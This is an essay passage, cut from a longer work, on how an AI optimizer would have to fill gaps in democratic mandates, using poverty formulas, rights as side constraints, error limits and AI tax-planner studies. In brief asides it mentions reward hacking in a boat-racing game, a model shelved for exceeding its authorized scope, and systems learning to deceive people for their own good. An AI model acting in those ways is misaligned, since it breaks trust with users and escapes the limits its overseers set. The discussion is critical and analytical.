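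Even when every method gives a definite answer, the answers can differ. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, give an example with seven voters that fits the three poverty plans. Four voters rank A first, then B, then C, as people who count heads would. Two rank B first, then C, then A, perhaps because they most want the poorest to reach the line. The last voter ranks C first, then B, then A, which is the order that power 2 produces. If the plan with the most first places wins, A wins with four of the seven. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, B wins by nine points to eight. People can defend either rule, and someone would still have to choose between them even if a machine knew all seven rankings.

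As Ingham (2013) explains it, the political scientist William Riker concluded from such results that "the will of the majority" often refers to nothing, even if all voters have fully formed and rational opinions. The theorems show that no rule works for every possible set of opinions, but they don't show that the problem arises often. Many electorates have opinions that don't cause it. If Cleo agreed with Ben on everything, for example, the majorities would be consistent.

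The defender can reply that citizens only have to reach a decision, not discover a collective will. But the decision then depends partly on the procedure. If Ana, Ben and Cleo vote on whole packages, each package gets one vote. If they vote on one proposal at a time and must stay consistent, the first two decisions settle the third. Voting on spending and taxes first leads to borrowing, while voting on spending and the budget first leads to a tax rise, so whoever sets the order can choose between these outcomes. Councils and parliaments manage this by fixing their procedures in advance, and members can challenge the order of business or bring the question back next year. If the city instead gives a machine all three majority decisions, the machine has to abandon one, and without an authorized rule for choosing which, its programmers will have chosen between debt, taxes and cuts.

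### Agreements that depend on vagueness

Voters may have approved the poverty sentence only because it didn't specify the power in the formula. Suppose 90 per cent of the electorate voted for it, but 40 per cent would choose plan A, 35 per cent plan C and 15 per cent plan B. No formula would have won a majority if the ballot had included one.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls agreements of this kind *incompletely theorized*. People may agree on an abstract principle, such as equality, without agreeing on what it requires in particular cases, or they may agree on a particular result for different reasons. Sunstein mostly defends such agreements, especially the second kind, because they let people who disagree deeply make decisions together and still respect one another.

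This complicates the argument from Mökander and Schroeder that optimization could open up politics by forcing people to state their ends in formal terms. It might, and the city might have its best debate about poverty yet. But the city might also lose the agreement. If the 40 per cent and the 35 per cent each refuse the other's formula, neither the people on £90 nor those on £50 get anything. A programmer who quietly fills in the formula avoids that outcome by giving one faction what it wanted and attributing the choice to everybody.

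Legislatures can also leave part of a target to be defined later. One target in the British Act combined low income with "material deprivation", a term Parliament left open. According to the official notes on the Act, *National Targets, Strategies and Reports*, the government could define the term by regulation and update the definition as living standards changed, subject to Parliament's approval. Those who defined the term had the authority to do so, and a later Parliament could change their definition.

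Under Sunstein's second kind of agreement, the machine could instead list plans A, B and C, and a majority might settle on one, or on a compromise between them, without agreeing on why. That would decide this week's spending. But citizens would be choosing the means, which the ends–means reply leaves to the machine, and the machine would still lack instructions for when incomes changed.

### Contracts that nobody can finish

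Filling gaps in instructions is also an old problem in contract law. Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a legal scholar, use it to explain why designers so often give AI systems the wrong objective. The ideal contract is a *complete contingent contract*, which states what an agent will receive for every action in every possible state of the world. Economists and lawyers have long recognized that people can rarely write one. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

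Contracts are incomplete for several reasons, and most of them also apply to the objectives people write for machines. Nobody can foresee every situation. Writing more terms takes time and money. Some things that matter are too hard to describe or check. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle targets that gave points without finishing the race.

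They also describe contracts that people leave incomplete on purpose. The parties may expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, or they may want a court to fill the gap once the facts are known. Another reason comes from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who argued that paying teachers by their pupils' test scores can make them neglect work that is harder to measure, such as teaching creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. By the same reasoning, the city might do well to reward its school system less for test scores, or not at all.

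Human agents can cope with gaps in a contract because it includes more than its written terms. Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room, and a vase appears in the way after they have agreed on the pay. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it because she knows that other people would blame her for breaking it and that a court might make her pay. A robot that earns a reward only for moving boxes will knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want engineers to build machines that, like the worker, can work out what a community would consider wrong and count that against an action.

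This would fill many gaps in a mandate. Almost everyone would object to taking the last £50 from a thousand poor people to give it to a thousand others, so a machine that could read the city's norms wouldn't do it. But the city has no settled norm for choosing between power 0 and power 2. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognize that the vase can also be a hard case. The boxes may contain urgent medical supplies, or the vase may be sacred to the patients who need them. When the worker can't tell what the community would accept, she may have to turn to lawyers and courts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether machines will need such specialized institutions. They also point out that combining people's interests into one measure of social welfare requires collective judgements about which values to pursue, so the result will conflict with some people's values.

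### Could a cleverer machine infer what voters meant?

A defender could reply that the machine should treat the mandate as the worker treats her contract. It can work out what the voters meant from their circumstances, their past votes and what they have said about poverty. Working out how a voter would answer a question is a prediction task, so the defender may assume that the machine is superb at it.

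Remesh, a platform that the United Nations uses in peacebuilding, already estimates how participants would vote on statements they haven't seen, with a reported accuracy of 75 to 80 per cent. Revel and Pénigaud also cite research in which a language model read an hours-long interview with each person and then simulated that person's behaviour with 85 per cent accuracy.

Even a perfect predictor could have no settled preference to predict, because many of the people who voted to reduce poverty have never considered whether they would rather help 10,000 people a little or 2,000 people a lot. Their answers would depend partly on how someone asked. A voter told that plan A takes 10,000 people out of poverty and plan C takes out none may choose A. The same voter may choose C if told that plan A gives nothing to people living on half the poverty line. Revel and Pénigaud argue more generally that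 preferences respond to the available options and the setting, so a secret ballot and a public vote can produce different results without either being the true one. The predictor could forecast the voter's answer to each version of the question, but someone would still have to decide which version counts.

Many voters do have firm views, and the machine might be exactly right about them. It would then face the problem of the seven voters. Systems that infer preferences also have to combine them, and their designers have chosen different ways to do it. The Habermas Machine predicts how each participant would rank a set of draft statements and combines the rankings by an established voting rule. The participants then vote on the best four. Generative Social Choice, a method from a Harvard laboratory, produces several statements, chosen so that every sufficiently large group with a shared view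 gets one it supports. Remesh looks for statements with support across groups. In Revel and Pénigaud's illustration, 80 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans approve one statement, while 30 per cent of Democrats and 35 per cent of Republicans approve another. Remesh's approach selects the second, because its lowest support in either party is higher. If the parties are the same size, the first has more support overall, at 45 per cent against 32.5 per cent.

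So even if the machine knows what every voter wants, someone must still choose a rule for combining the votes. Citizens could make that choice. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that setting a system's training objective is itself a collective decision, though a small number of people usually make it now. They would also let a democratic body, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, decide how much weight each group's preferences should carry. A vote on how to combine votes needs its own rule, which threatens a regress. Constitutions deal with this by fixing the rules for elections beforehand and providing a way to amend them, and a city could do the same for its machine. This gives the defender a real answer, but it depends on a political decision about the rule, which better inference cannot replace.

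The defender might drop the voters' intentions and ask the machine to find the morally right power instead. That would abandon the ends–means reply, and Christiano's objection to a panel of moral experts would apply to the machine too. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, add that anyone who sets a machine's limits must identify the relevant reasons in every scenario and weigh them to reach a verdict, and that nobody can be certain which verdict is correct.

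Revel and Pénigaud conclude that inferred judgements should inform politics but never bind anyone. They argue that voters can see how a ballot counts their votes equally, whereas nobody can check whether a language model has given equal attention to everyone's views. Better technology might make that easier to check. They also argue that a language model can't be held responsible for its decisions, but a council that adopted those decisions could be.

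Their argument about representation doesn't depend on such defects. Any account of what the people want is an interpretation, and citizens must be able to reject it. If one account were accepted as a perfect expression of the people's will, its supporters could silence opponents by appealing to a will that the opponents supposedly share. Someone who prefers plan C can campaign against a council that has chosen plan A and argue that the council misread the vote. If the city accepts the machine's inference as what its people really meant, that argument is no longer open to her, even though the voters never considered the question.

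## Deciding which means are forbidden

Suppose the city's voters adopt one of the poverty formulas by a procedure they all accept. The machine will then consider every method that lowers poverty as the formula measures it. It could read claimants' private messages to find undeclared income. It could send false threats of prosecution to scare off people who don't qualify. It could force people on £50 a week into jobs they have turned down, or seize empty flats and use the rent for larger grants. Any of these might reduce poverty, and a voter who objects to them can still want poverty reduced.

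Some people object to such methods because of their results, which a fuller measure could count. But many would object to the false threats even if nobody ever found out, just as some parents object to monitoring even when nobody misuses the data. A vote on the goal alone leaves out these objections to the methods themselves.

### Two ways to protect a right

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave a classic account of such limits in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He distinguished two ways of protecting a right. One is to treat respect for the right as a goal and minimize total violations, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights". The other is to treat the right as a *side constraint*, a limit on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing violations.

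The two approaches conflict when one violation would prevent several. LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* gives the example of punishing a person known to be innocent to calm a mob that would otherwise violate more people's rights. The goal of minimizing violations would justify the punishment, but a side constraint forbids it even though the mob will then do more harm.

An optimizer told to minimize deception in the city would lie to claimants once if the lie exposed a swindler who lies to them every day. Told to minimize surveillance, it would open some residents' post to break up a gang that reads everybody's. It would also coerce a few people to stop others from coercing many, and take a landlord's building to stop him from taking his tenants' belongings. Side constraints on the optimizer's own conduct would rule out all four actions.

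Nozick based his argument for side constraints on the separateness of people. A person who accepts some pain now to avoid worse pain later also gets the benefit. Nozick argued that a society cannot justify harming one member to spare others greater harm in the same way, because society is not a person who both suffers the harm and enjoys the benefit. It consists only of separate people, and using one of them for the others' benefit gives that person nothing in return.

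This reply is weaker than it looks. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out, a utilitarian need not believe in any such social being, and may just think it rational to keep losses as low as possible, whoever bears them. Nozick needs the further claim that a benefit can make up for a loss only within a single life. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) adds that his discussion slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". A voter might agree that people's separateness counts heavily against sacrificing one for another, and still think that a large enough benefit could justify it.

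The city can use Nozick's idea of a constraint without accepting his list of rights. He argued that nobody may seize the fruits of another person's labour, and his minimal state doesn't tax people. If the £100,000 a week comes from taxes, he would object to the poverty programme whatever plan the machine chose.

### Why a list of bans is never finished

An optimizer can easily handle constraints by discarding every plan that breaks one and picking the best of the rest. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose this structure for AI systems, with competence as the objective and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints. They explain why honesty can't just be one of the things the system maximizes. A system that evaluates its actions by their outcomes would learn to lie to people for their own good, for example by exaggerating a treatment's benefits because that makes patients more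 likely to stick to it.

A defender of the ends–means reply can let citizens vote on the constraints as well as the goals. But a machine may not obey the limits they set. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 partly because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Even if a machine obeyed perfectly, voters would still have decisions to make.

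Citizens can't forbid methods they have never heard of, as with the mood-reading software in schools, and a good optimizer will often find a close substitute for a method they do forbid. If they ban reading private messages, it may estimate people's incomes from their electricity use. If they ban that too, it may pay neighbours for reports. The city could instead permit only the methods on an approved list. That would keep out all unforeseen methods, including harmless ones, but finding new methods is much of the reason for using a superb machine.

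The voters also have to define their terms. Nearly everybody might vote for "no surveillance of claimants" and still disagree about whether the ban covers a single identity check or a monthly comparison with tax records. In India, officials have tied many benefits to Aadhaar, a national identity system. IDR's *India's digital welfare system is quietly eroding people's basic rights* describes "continuous surveillance" as an organizing principle of the country's welfare delivery, while supporters present digital systems as a neutral way to make it more efficient. A machine barred from surveillance would need a definition that settles this disagreement.

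Honesty also needs interpreting. Kazeev and Phan would let an AI assistant write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. That line is reasonable, though a stricter person would forbid the one-sided pitch too. Kazeev and Phan admit that the system's strictness about such standards is a "pragmatic compromise", because users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for asking for a pitch.

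Constraints can also conflict. Suppose the voters forbid the city from refusing eligible claimants, paying ineligible ones, or looking at bank records. Without the records, the city can't always tell who is eligible, so it may break a rule whether it pays or refuses a doubtful claimant. Kazeev and Phan's fallback is for the system to decline the task, since an assistant can avoid deceiving anyone by saying nothing. The city can't use this fallback, because paying nobody would mean refusing all 12,000 eligible people.

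Nozick avoids this kind of conflict because his basic rights are all negative. They forbid people to do certain things to others and never require them to help, so a person who does nothing violates none of them. But a right to a payment requires the city to act. Once voters add constraints of this kind, they may rule out every plan, in which case somebody has to decide which constraint to override.

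### Bans under uncertainty

An absolute ban is hard to apply when nobody knows whether an action would break it. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) discusses Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong to knowingly punish the innocent. Courts are never certain that a defendant is guilty, so if they had to be certain, they could never convict anybody. Courts that may convict on less will sooner or later punish innocent people, and whoever sets them up knows this in advance.

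Huemer considers three ways to apply an absolute ban under uncertainty. Suppose the city must never refuse an eligible person, and a claimant's file suggests a 4 per cent chance that he is eligible.

- If the ban covers any risk at all, the city must pay him, along with almost everybody else who applies.
- If the ban covers only certain violations, it will almost never apply, because the city is almost never certain.
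- If the ban applies above some threshold, such as 5 per cent, the city may refuse him.

The threshold is the only workable choice of the three, but somebody has to pick the number, and no principle justifies 5 per cent over 4 or 6.

Risks also add up. If the city refuses two such claimants, there is about an 8 per cent chance (1 − 0.96²) that at least one is eligible. With a hundred claimants the chance is about 98 per cent. The city is therefore allowed to refuse each of them separately but not all of them in one decision, so whether a refusal is permitted could depend on whether the software handles files one at a time or in batches.

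Some philosophers reply that the threshold should apply to the risk each person bears. That solves the problem of batches, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reports two objections. The first is that risks to the same person also add up. If an eligible claimant is checked every month, with a separate 4 per cent chance of a wrongful refusal each time, the chance of at least one in a year is about 39 per cent. The second, from Huemer, is that the rule could allow the city to impose a 4 per cent risk on 10,000 eligible people, and so refuse about 400 of them, while forbidding it to impose a 6 per cent risk on one.

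Governments can't avoid these problems by being careful. Any large enough criminal justice system will convict an innocent person, and any new technology that pollutes or causes accidents will probably harm somebody who never agreed to it. In practice, a government has to decide how many of these harms to accept.

### A limit on wrongful refusals

In the poverty programme, the city has £100,000 a week and 12,000 eligible people. Some people who aren't eligible also apply. The machine correctly predicts what three levels of checking would achieve.

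| Checks | Wrongful refusals | Share of the 12,000 | Money that reaches the poor each week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0% | £80,000 |
| Moderate | 120 | 1% | £90,000 |
| Strict | 480 | 4% | £96,000 |

The rest of the budget goes on false claims and on the checks themselves. The voters have told the machine to get as much money as possible to the poor without wrongly refusing too many of them. If "too many" means more than 0 per cent, the machine chooses no checks; if more than 1 per cent, moderate checks; and if more than 5 per cent, strict checks. The 5 per cent limit rules out nothing here, because the machine would choose strict checks even with no limit.

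All three numbers are compatible with a vote to reduce poverty and treat claimants fairly. The difference between the second and the third is £6,000 a week for the poor and 360 more people whom the city turns away by mistake. If a programmer chooses between 1 and 5 per cent, the programmer is deciding a contested question of value, even though the voters chose the goal and approved the principle behind the limit.

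India has faced a similar choice. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) used large-scale randomized and natural experiments to study stricter biometric identity checks in the country's largest social protection programme. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost benefits at some point during the reforms. Someone who cares mainly about corruption and someone who cares mainly about exclusion could both accept these findings and still disagree about whether to repeat the reform.

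A percentage also doesn't show who is wrongly excluded. The people whom moderate checks wrongly exclude might all be among the 2,000 living on £50 a week, perhaps because they have no fixed address or papers. The error rate for that group would then be 6 per cent, even though the average would still be 1 per cent. The voters might want a separate limit for the poorest, or for each district, which would give them more numbers to choose.

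### The price implied by a limit

The city's choice also reveals how much money for the poor it is prepared to give up to avoid a wrongful refusal. Let p be the value, in pounds a week, that the city places on avoiding one. Moving from no checks to moderate checks brings the poor another £10,000 and causes 120 wrongful refusals. This is worth doing only if:

10,000 > 120p, so p < 83.33

Moving from moderate to strict checks brings another £6,000 and causes 360 more refusals. The city is right to stop at moderate checks only if:

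6,000 < 360p, so p > 16.67

A city that chooses moderate checks therefore acts as if avoiding one wrongful refusal were worth between £16.67 and £83.33 a week. Choosing no checks implies a value of at least £83.33, and choosing strict checks implies at most £16.67. The voters may never have thought about these figures, but a city that valued avoiding a wrongful refusal at £10 a week, and otherwise cared only about money for the poor, would have chosen strict checks.

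This is an instance of a general result in optimization. The *shadow price* of a limit is how much the best achievable result would improve if the limit were one unit looser. Suppose the city can mix its regimes. With strict checks in a third of its districts and moderate checks elsewhere, for example, it would make 240 wrongful refusals and get £92,000 to the poor. When the limit is between 1 and 4 per cent, each extra wrongful refusal it allows brings the poor another £16.67. Below 1 per cent, each brings them £83.33, and above 4 per cent, each brings nothing. At exactly 1 per cent, loosening the limit gains the poor £16.67 per refusal and tightening it costs them £83.33, which are the two ends of the range above.

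An optimizer acts as if there were a price when it can mix its options freely, but it may not when it must choose a single one. Suppose moderate checks had delivered only £83,000. They would be better than no checks only if p were below £25, and better than strict checks only if p were above about £36, so no single price could justify them. Under a limit of 1 per cent, the optimizer would still choose them if the city had to use one regime everywhere. If the city could mix regimes, it would do better with strict checks in a quarter of the city and none elsewhere, which would get £84,000 to the poor with the same 120 refusals.

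The price of avoiding a refusal can also change without a vote. Suppose new software lets strict checks deliver £99,000 a week with the same 480 refusals. A city that keeps its 1 per cent limit now gives up £9,000 a week to avoid 360 refusals, or £25 each instead of £16.67. Its voters might be glad to pay that, or they might have chosen a looser limit if they had known.

### What the Nozickian reply rescues

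A follower of Nozick would say that this calculation misses the point of a right. A person who refuses to betray a friend for £1,000 does so because they don't treat friendship as something to sell, not because they value it at more than £1,000. Similarly, an economist can work out what the city gave up by respecting its claimants, but that sum is a consequence of respecting them and wasn't the city's reason for doing so.

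The reply is right about the reasons, and the difference has practical effects. Suppose two cities use moderate checks. One values avoiding a wrongful refusal at £20 a week, and the other limits wrongful refusals to 1 per cent. When new software raises the benefit of strict checks to £25 per extra wrongful refusal, the first city switches to strict checks and wrongly refuses another 360 people, while the second keeps its moderate checks. If voters want claimants to stay protected whenever mistreating them becomes more profitable, they should ask for a limit.

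An absolute ban also works well against deliberate wrongs. The city can forbid the machine to lie to claimants, to take one poor person's last £50 to help another, or to refuse a claimant it has found eligible. The machine can always obey by doing something else, so nobody has to set an acceptable number of lies. Such bans cover many of the means people find most disturbing.

Errors are a harder case, because the city has to choose how many to allow. It could choose zero and abolish the checks, which would cost the poor £16,000 a week compared with strict checks. But even without checks, offices lose forms and misspell names, so an absolute ban on any risk of wrongful refusal would forbid the city to run the programme at all. A defender of the ban could say that it covers only refusals the city intends, and that errors are side effects the city foresees but doesn't intend. That would allow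 checks, but it would also leave the city free to choose the 1 per cent limit, the 5 per cent limit or no limit.

Nozick's own views don't settle the matter either. The natural rights he recognizes are negative, so a claimant has no natural right to the payment, and the city would need another argument for treating the entitlement as a constraint. His position on prices also shifted. In one chapter, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him, he allows some violations of a person's rights without consent if the violator compensates the victim. A city that followed that rule would have to set the compensation, and the amount would work much like a price. But Nozick also wrote that such a system "embodies the use of persons as means", and he later returned to the stronger view that compensation isn't enough.

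Some philosophers who believe in moral constraints think they are absolute, while others think a constraint may give way, especially if nothing else would prevent a catastrophe (*Deontological ethics*, Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011). Nozick left open whether rights may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Voters who want an exception for catastrophes have to say how bad things must be for it to apply. If they allow the government to kill an innocent person only when doing so would save at least 1,000 others, they in effect weigh the killing 1,000 times as heavily as letting one person die.

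The most promising formal defence absolutely bans violations that are certain to occur but tolerates some risk of them. The entry on moral uncertainty describes a proposal to cap the value of any amount of a good, and to give each violation a negative value larger than the cap. Suppose that saving lives can never be worth more than 100 points, and killing an innocent person counts as minus 1,000. Then no number of lives saved can justify a certain killing, but saving enough of them can justify a risk of killing of up to 10 per cent. This gives followers of Nozick most of what they want, since no gain can justify a known violation.

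It also shows how much remains to be chosen. With a cap of 10 points, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 per cent, and with a cap of 500, it would be 50 per cent. To apply the same method to the poverty programme, someone would have to choose the figures for wrongful refusals, and people who agreed that the city must never knowingly refuse an eligible person could still disagree about those figures. A council could set them after seeing the machine's forecasts, and voters could replace the council. But if the voters approve only the words "no eligible person shall be refused", whoever turns those words into a number decides whether the city wrongly refuses 120 people or 480.

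## Setting the exchange rate between goals

Limits rule out some plans, but the machine still has to choose among the rest. When citizens want more than one thing, that choice depends on how much of one goal the machine may give up for another. The limit on wrongful refusals implied such a rate, in pounds a week, although nobody had stated it. Many mandates list several goals without setting any rate between them.

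Suppose a country's voters approve the words "prosperity and equality", and the government asks a machine to design an income tax. For each schedule of tax rates, the machine forecasts how much income the country will produce, on a scale where the schedule that produces the most gets 100. It also forecasts how equally people will share that income, from 0 if one person gets everything to 1 if everyone gets the same.

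| Tax schedule | Productivity | Equality | Productivity × equality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 100 | 0.50 | 50 |
| Middle | 80 | 0.65 | 52 |
| Heavy | 60 | 0.80 | 48 |

### What the machine can settle alone

Suppose the machine also finds a schedule with a productivity of 70 and an equality of 0.60. The middle schedule is better on both counts, so nobody who wants prosperity and equality has a reason to choose the new one, and the machine can discard it without asking anyone.

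The options that survive this test form the *Pareto frontier*. Improving any of them on one goal means losing something on another. In the tax example, the light, middle and heavy schedules are all on the frontier. Economists also draw frontiers between the welfare of different groups. In *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), for example, a policy is on the frontier if raising one group's welfare would mean lowering another's.

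Finding the frontier is a question of means, and a better machine will find a better frontier. It might find a schedule with a productivity of 90 and an equality of 0.70, which would make the middle schedule pointless. But the light schedule would still produce more and the heavy one would be more equal, so someone would still have to choose among the three.

### Why a ranking is not enough

Voters could add that prosperity matters more than equality. On a strict reading, the machine would rank schedules by productivity and use equality only to break ties. It would choose the light schedule even over one with a productivity of 99 and an equality of 0.95, which few people who put prosperity first would want.

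On any looser reading, the ranking leaves the exchange rate open. Moving from the light schedule to the heavy one lowers productivity by 40 points and raises equality by 30 hundredths, a loss of about 1.33 points for each hundredth gained. One voter who puts prosperity first might give up to 1 point for a hundredth of equality, while another who also puts prosperity first might give up to 1.5. The first should choose the light schedule and the second the heavy one.

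Asking voters for percentages doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a voter wants prosperity to count for 55 per cent and equality for 45 per cent. The machine has to rescale productivity before adding it to equality. If it divides productivity by 100, the light schedule gets the highest score, 0.775 against 0.69 for the heavy one. If it divides by 200, perhaps because a richer neighbour produces that much, the heavy schedule wins by 0.525 to 0.50. The voter gave the same percentages in both cases, so whoever sets the scale decides which tax schedule wins.

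### Multiplying or adding

If the machine multiplies the two goals, the middle schedule wins, as the table shows. If it adds them, with productivity divided by 100 and given a weight w, the score is:

w × (productivity / 100) + (1 − w) × equality

The light schedule wins when w is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent, and the heavy one wins when w is below that. At exactly 3/7 all three schedules tie, so the middle one never wins outright.

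The reason is that each step along the frontier trades productivity for equality at the same rate. Going from light to middle gives up 20 points of productivity for 0.15 of equality, and so does going from middle to heavy. A sum has a constant exchange rate, so if the first step is worth taking, the second is too. A product has a rate that changes as one goal becomes scarce. At the light schedule, where equality is low, a hundredth of equality is worth 2 points of productivity, but at the heavy schedule it is worth only 0.75. Gaining that hundredth means giving up about 1.33 points anywhere on the frontier, so the product rises when the machine moves from either end toward the middle.

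Economists picture the rates as *indifference curves*, lines joining combinations of goals that count as equally good. In *Tax Salience* (2026), the best tax schedule is the point where the frontier touches the highest curve it can reach. A forecaster can draw the frontier, but the curves depend on how much people care about each goal.

Multiplying prosperity by equality is one choice among many, though it may look like a neutral compromise. Someone who cares more about equality could square it first, which gives the heavy schedule the highest score, while someone who cares less could take its square root, which puts the light schedule first. The middle schedule scores highest only if the power on equality is between about 0.85 and 1.39. A politician could defend any of these formulas as a faithful reading of "prosperity and equality".

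### The AI Economist

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained a program to set income taxes in a simulated economy, a task that required setting an exchange rate between goals. Sætra cites this system in his defence of AI government.

The economy has four workers on a grid. They collect wood and stone, trade with one another, and earn coins by building houses. The least skilled worker earns 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled 22.2. Each worker is a program that learns by trial and error to gain coins with little labour, and each extra coin is worth less to it than the last. The rules assign no jobs, but the less skilled workers learned to gather materials and sell them, and the most skilled one learned to buy materials and build.

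Another learning program, the planner, sets the tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of every tax period. The system then shares the revenue equally among the workers. The workers learn how to do well under the taxes, while the planner learns which taxes raise its own score once the workers have adapted. Training is unstable because each side's learning changes the problem the other has to solve. Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by first training the workers without taxes, then gradually raising the planner's maximum rate from 10 to 100 per cent.

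The planner could have learned to pursue any score. Zheng and colleagues list several candidates, including the wellbeing of the poorest worker alone and the total wellbeing of all workers. For their main experiments they chose equality multiplied by productivity. They measured equality as 1 minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, after adjusting the index for the number of workers.

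This formula contains exchange rates between people as well as between goals. With four workers, equality equals 1 minus the sum of the gaps between every pair of workers, divided by three times their total wealth. Multiplying by total wealth leaves total wealth minus a third of the gaps. If x₁ is the poorest worker's wealth and x₄ the richest's, that works out as:

2x₁ + (4/3)x₂ + (2/3)x₃ + 0x₄

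An extra coin for the poorest worker adds 2 to the score, and an extra coin for the richest adds nothing unless the planner taxes it and passes it on. Many voters might approve of these rates and others would be appalled, but few would guess them from the words "equality times productivity".

### What the reported gain measures

The planner scored 16 per cent higher than the next best system, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that works out tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax. Zheng and colleagues had set the formula to favour low earners in proportion to how little they earned. They found that this setting also tended to raise the product, but some of the 16 per cent may have arisen because only the planner was designed to maximise the product directly.

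The experiment also contains good evidence for the defender. The planner's taxes produced more income and more equality than either the Saez taxes or American federal rates, so anyone who values both goals should prefer the planner's taxes to the other two, whatever weights they use. Compared with no taxes, however, the planner's taxes produced 47 per cent more equality and 11 per cent less productivity, so a voter has to know the exchange rate between the two to say whether the country would be better off.

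The weights also influenced which options appeared in the results. Zheng and colleagues tried dividing all income equally, which produced nearly perfect equality but very low productivity. They left this option out of the comparison because it scored so badly, though a voter who put equality far ahead of income might have wanted to see it.

In a later paper, also called *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) made the comparison fairer by tuning the Saez formula to each objective. They trained the planner on two objectives: the product of equality and productivity, and the workers' average wellbeing, with more weight on those who earned less. With four workers, the planner beat Saez by 12 per cent on the product and 8 per cent on weighted wellbeing. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6 and 2 per cent.

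Among the older systems, the Saez taxes always did better than the American ones on weighted wellbeing, but often did worse on the product, especially with ten workers. The planner's own tax schedules were similar under the two objectives when there were four workers. They diverged with ten, and overall rates were lower when the planner maximized the product.

The 2020 paper also reports games in which people recruited online earned real money under the different taxes. On the product, the AI's schedule did about as well as the Saez schedule. On a measure that gave more weight to poorer players, it did significantly better, though that result came from a separate batch of games. Zheng and colleagues did not endorse the schedule for real economies, and they warned that somebody could use a future version to increase inequality and "hide this action behind the results of an AI system".

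### What later researchers did about the choice

In later work on learned tax policy, researchers have mostly continued to choose the formula themselves. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) and *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) present new ways to train a planner, but both again measure social welfare as output multiplied by equality. Zheng and colleagues described this formula as one choice among many, but it has become close to a convention.

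*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) fixes the weights differently. It simulates up to 100 workers with a language model, giving each a short biography and an income based on American census data. Its planner maximizes the workers' wellbeing, weighting each worker by 1 divided by their income before tax. Someone who earns $200,000 therefore counts a tenth as much as someone who earns $20,000. Economists often use weights that fall with income, but how fast they should fall is a political question.

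In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) hoped to avoid setting an exchange rate between goals. They asked a language model to adjust taxes for 50 simulated households over 120 months, and presented this as a way to design policy without "contentious welfare calculations". The model gave up some equality when production fell sharply and restored it when production recovered. But Wang and colleagues then judged which tax system was best by multiplying equality by productivity, which is itself a contentious welfare calculation. Their method may also make the exchange rate harder to dispute, because a citizen can object to a number in a formula but would first have to work out a rate that exists only in a language model's reasoning.

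Two other approaches keep the choice more visible. *Growth versus equity in a stochastic multiplicative wealth model* (2026) takes the degree of aversion to inequality as an input and calculates the best tax rate for it. One of its maps sets the degree at 1.5, which means that an extra pound counts about 2.8 times as much for one person as for someone twice as wealthy. A parliament could debate the degree of aversion and use such a model to see how the tax rate changed.

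*Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules* (2025) describes a search for carbon taxes that leave no one worse off. This avoids many disputes about whether one person's gain justifies another's loss. But several taxes may pass the test, and the method still uses a welfare formula to choose among them. The test also favours whatever people have at the start. If a country with the light schedule applied the test to income tax, the rich could block the heavy schedule because they would lose money.

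According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the AI Economist's ranking of tax systems still depends on the choice of welfare function.

### Letting people vote on the result

A defender's best reply is that people can set the weights themselves without writing a formula. They can live under different rules and vote for the one they prefer, and the machine can search for the rule that wins the most votes. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, tested this idea at the AI company DeepMind.

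They used an investment game for four players. In each round, every player receives some coins and decides how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a referee divides it among the players. One player always gets 10 coins a round, and the other three get the same smaller number, or 10 each in the equal version. Koster and colleagues compared the AI with three standard ways of dividing the fund:

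- *Strict egalitarian.* Everyone gets an equal share. Each coin that a player contributes earns that player only 0.4 coins back, so people are tempted to keep their money and live off the others.
- *Libertarian.* Players get back 1.6 coins for each coin they put in, which rewards contributions but preserves the initial inequality.
- *Liberal egalitarian.* Payouts depend on the share of their own coins that players contribute, so someone who gives 2 coins out of 2 gets as much as someone who gives 10 out of 10.

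The researchers recorded how people played and voted, and trained programs to imitate them. They then trained the AI referee to win as many votes as possible from these virtual players. New groups of people played 10 rounds under the AI's rule and 10 under a rival rule, then voted for the rule they wanted in a final paid round. The researchers added the new data to their model of the players and repeated the process.

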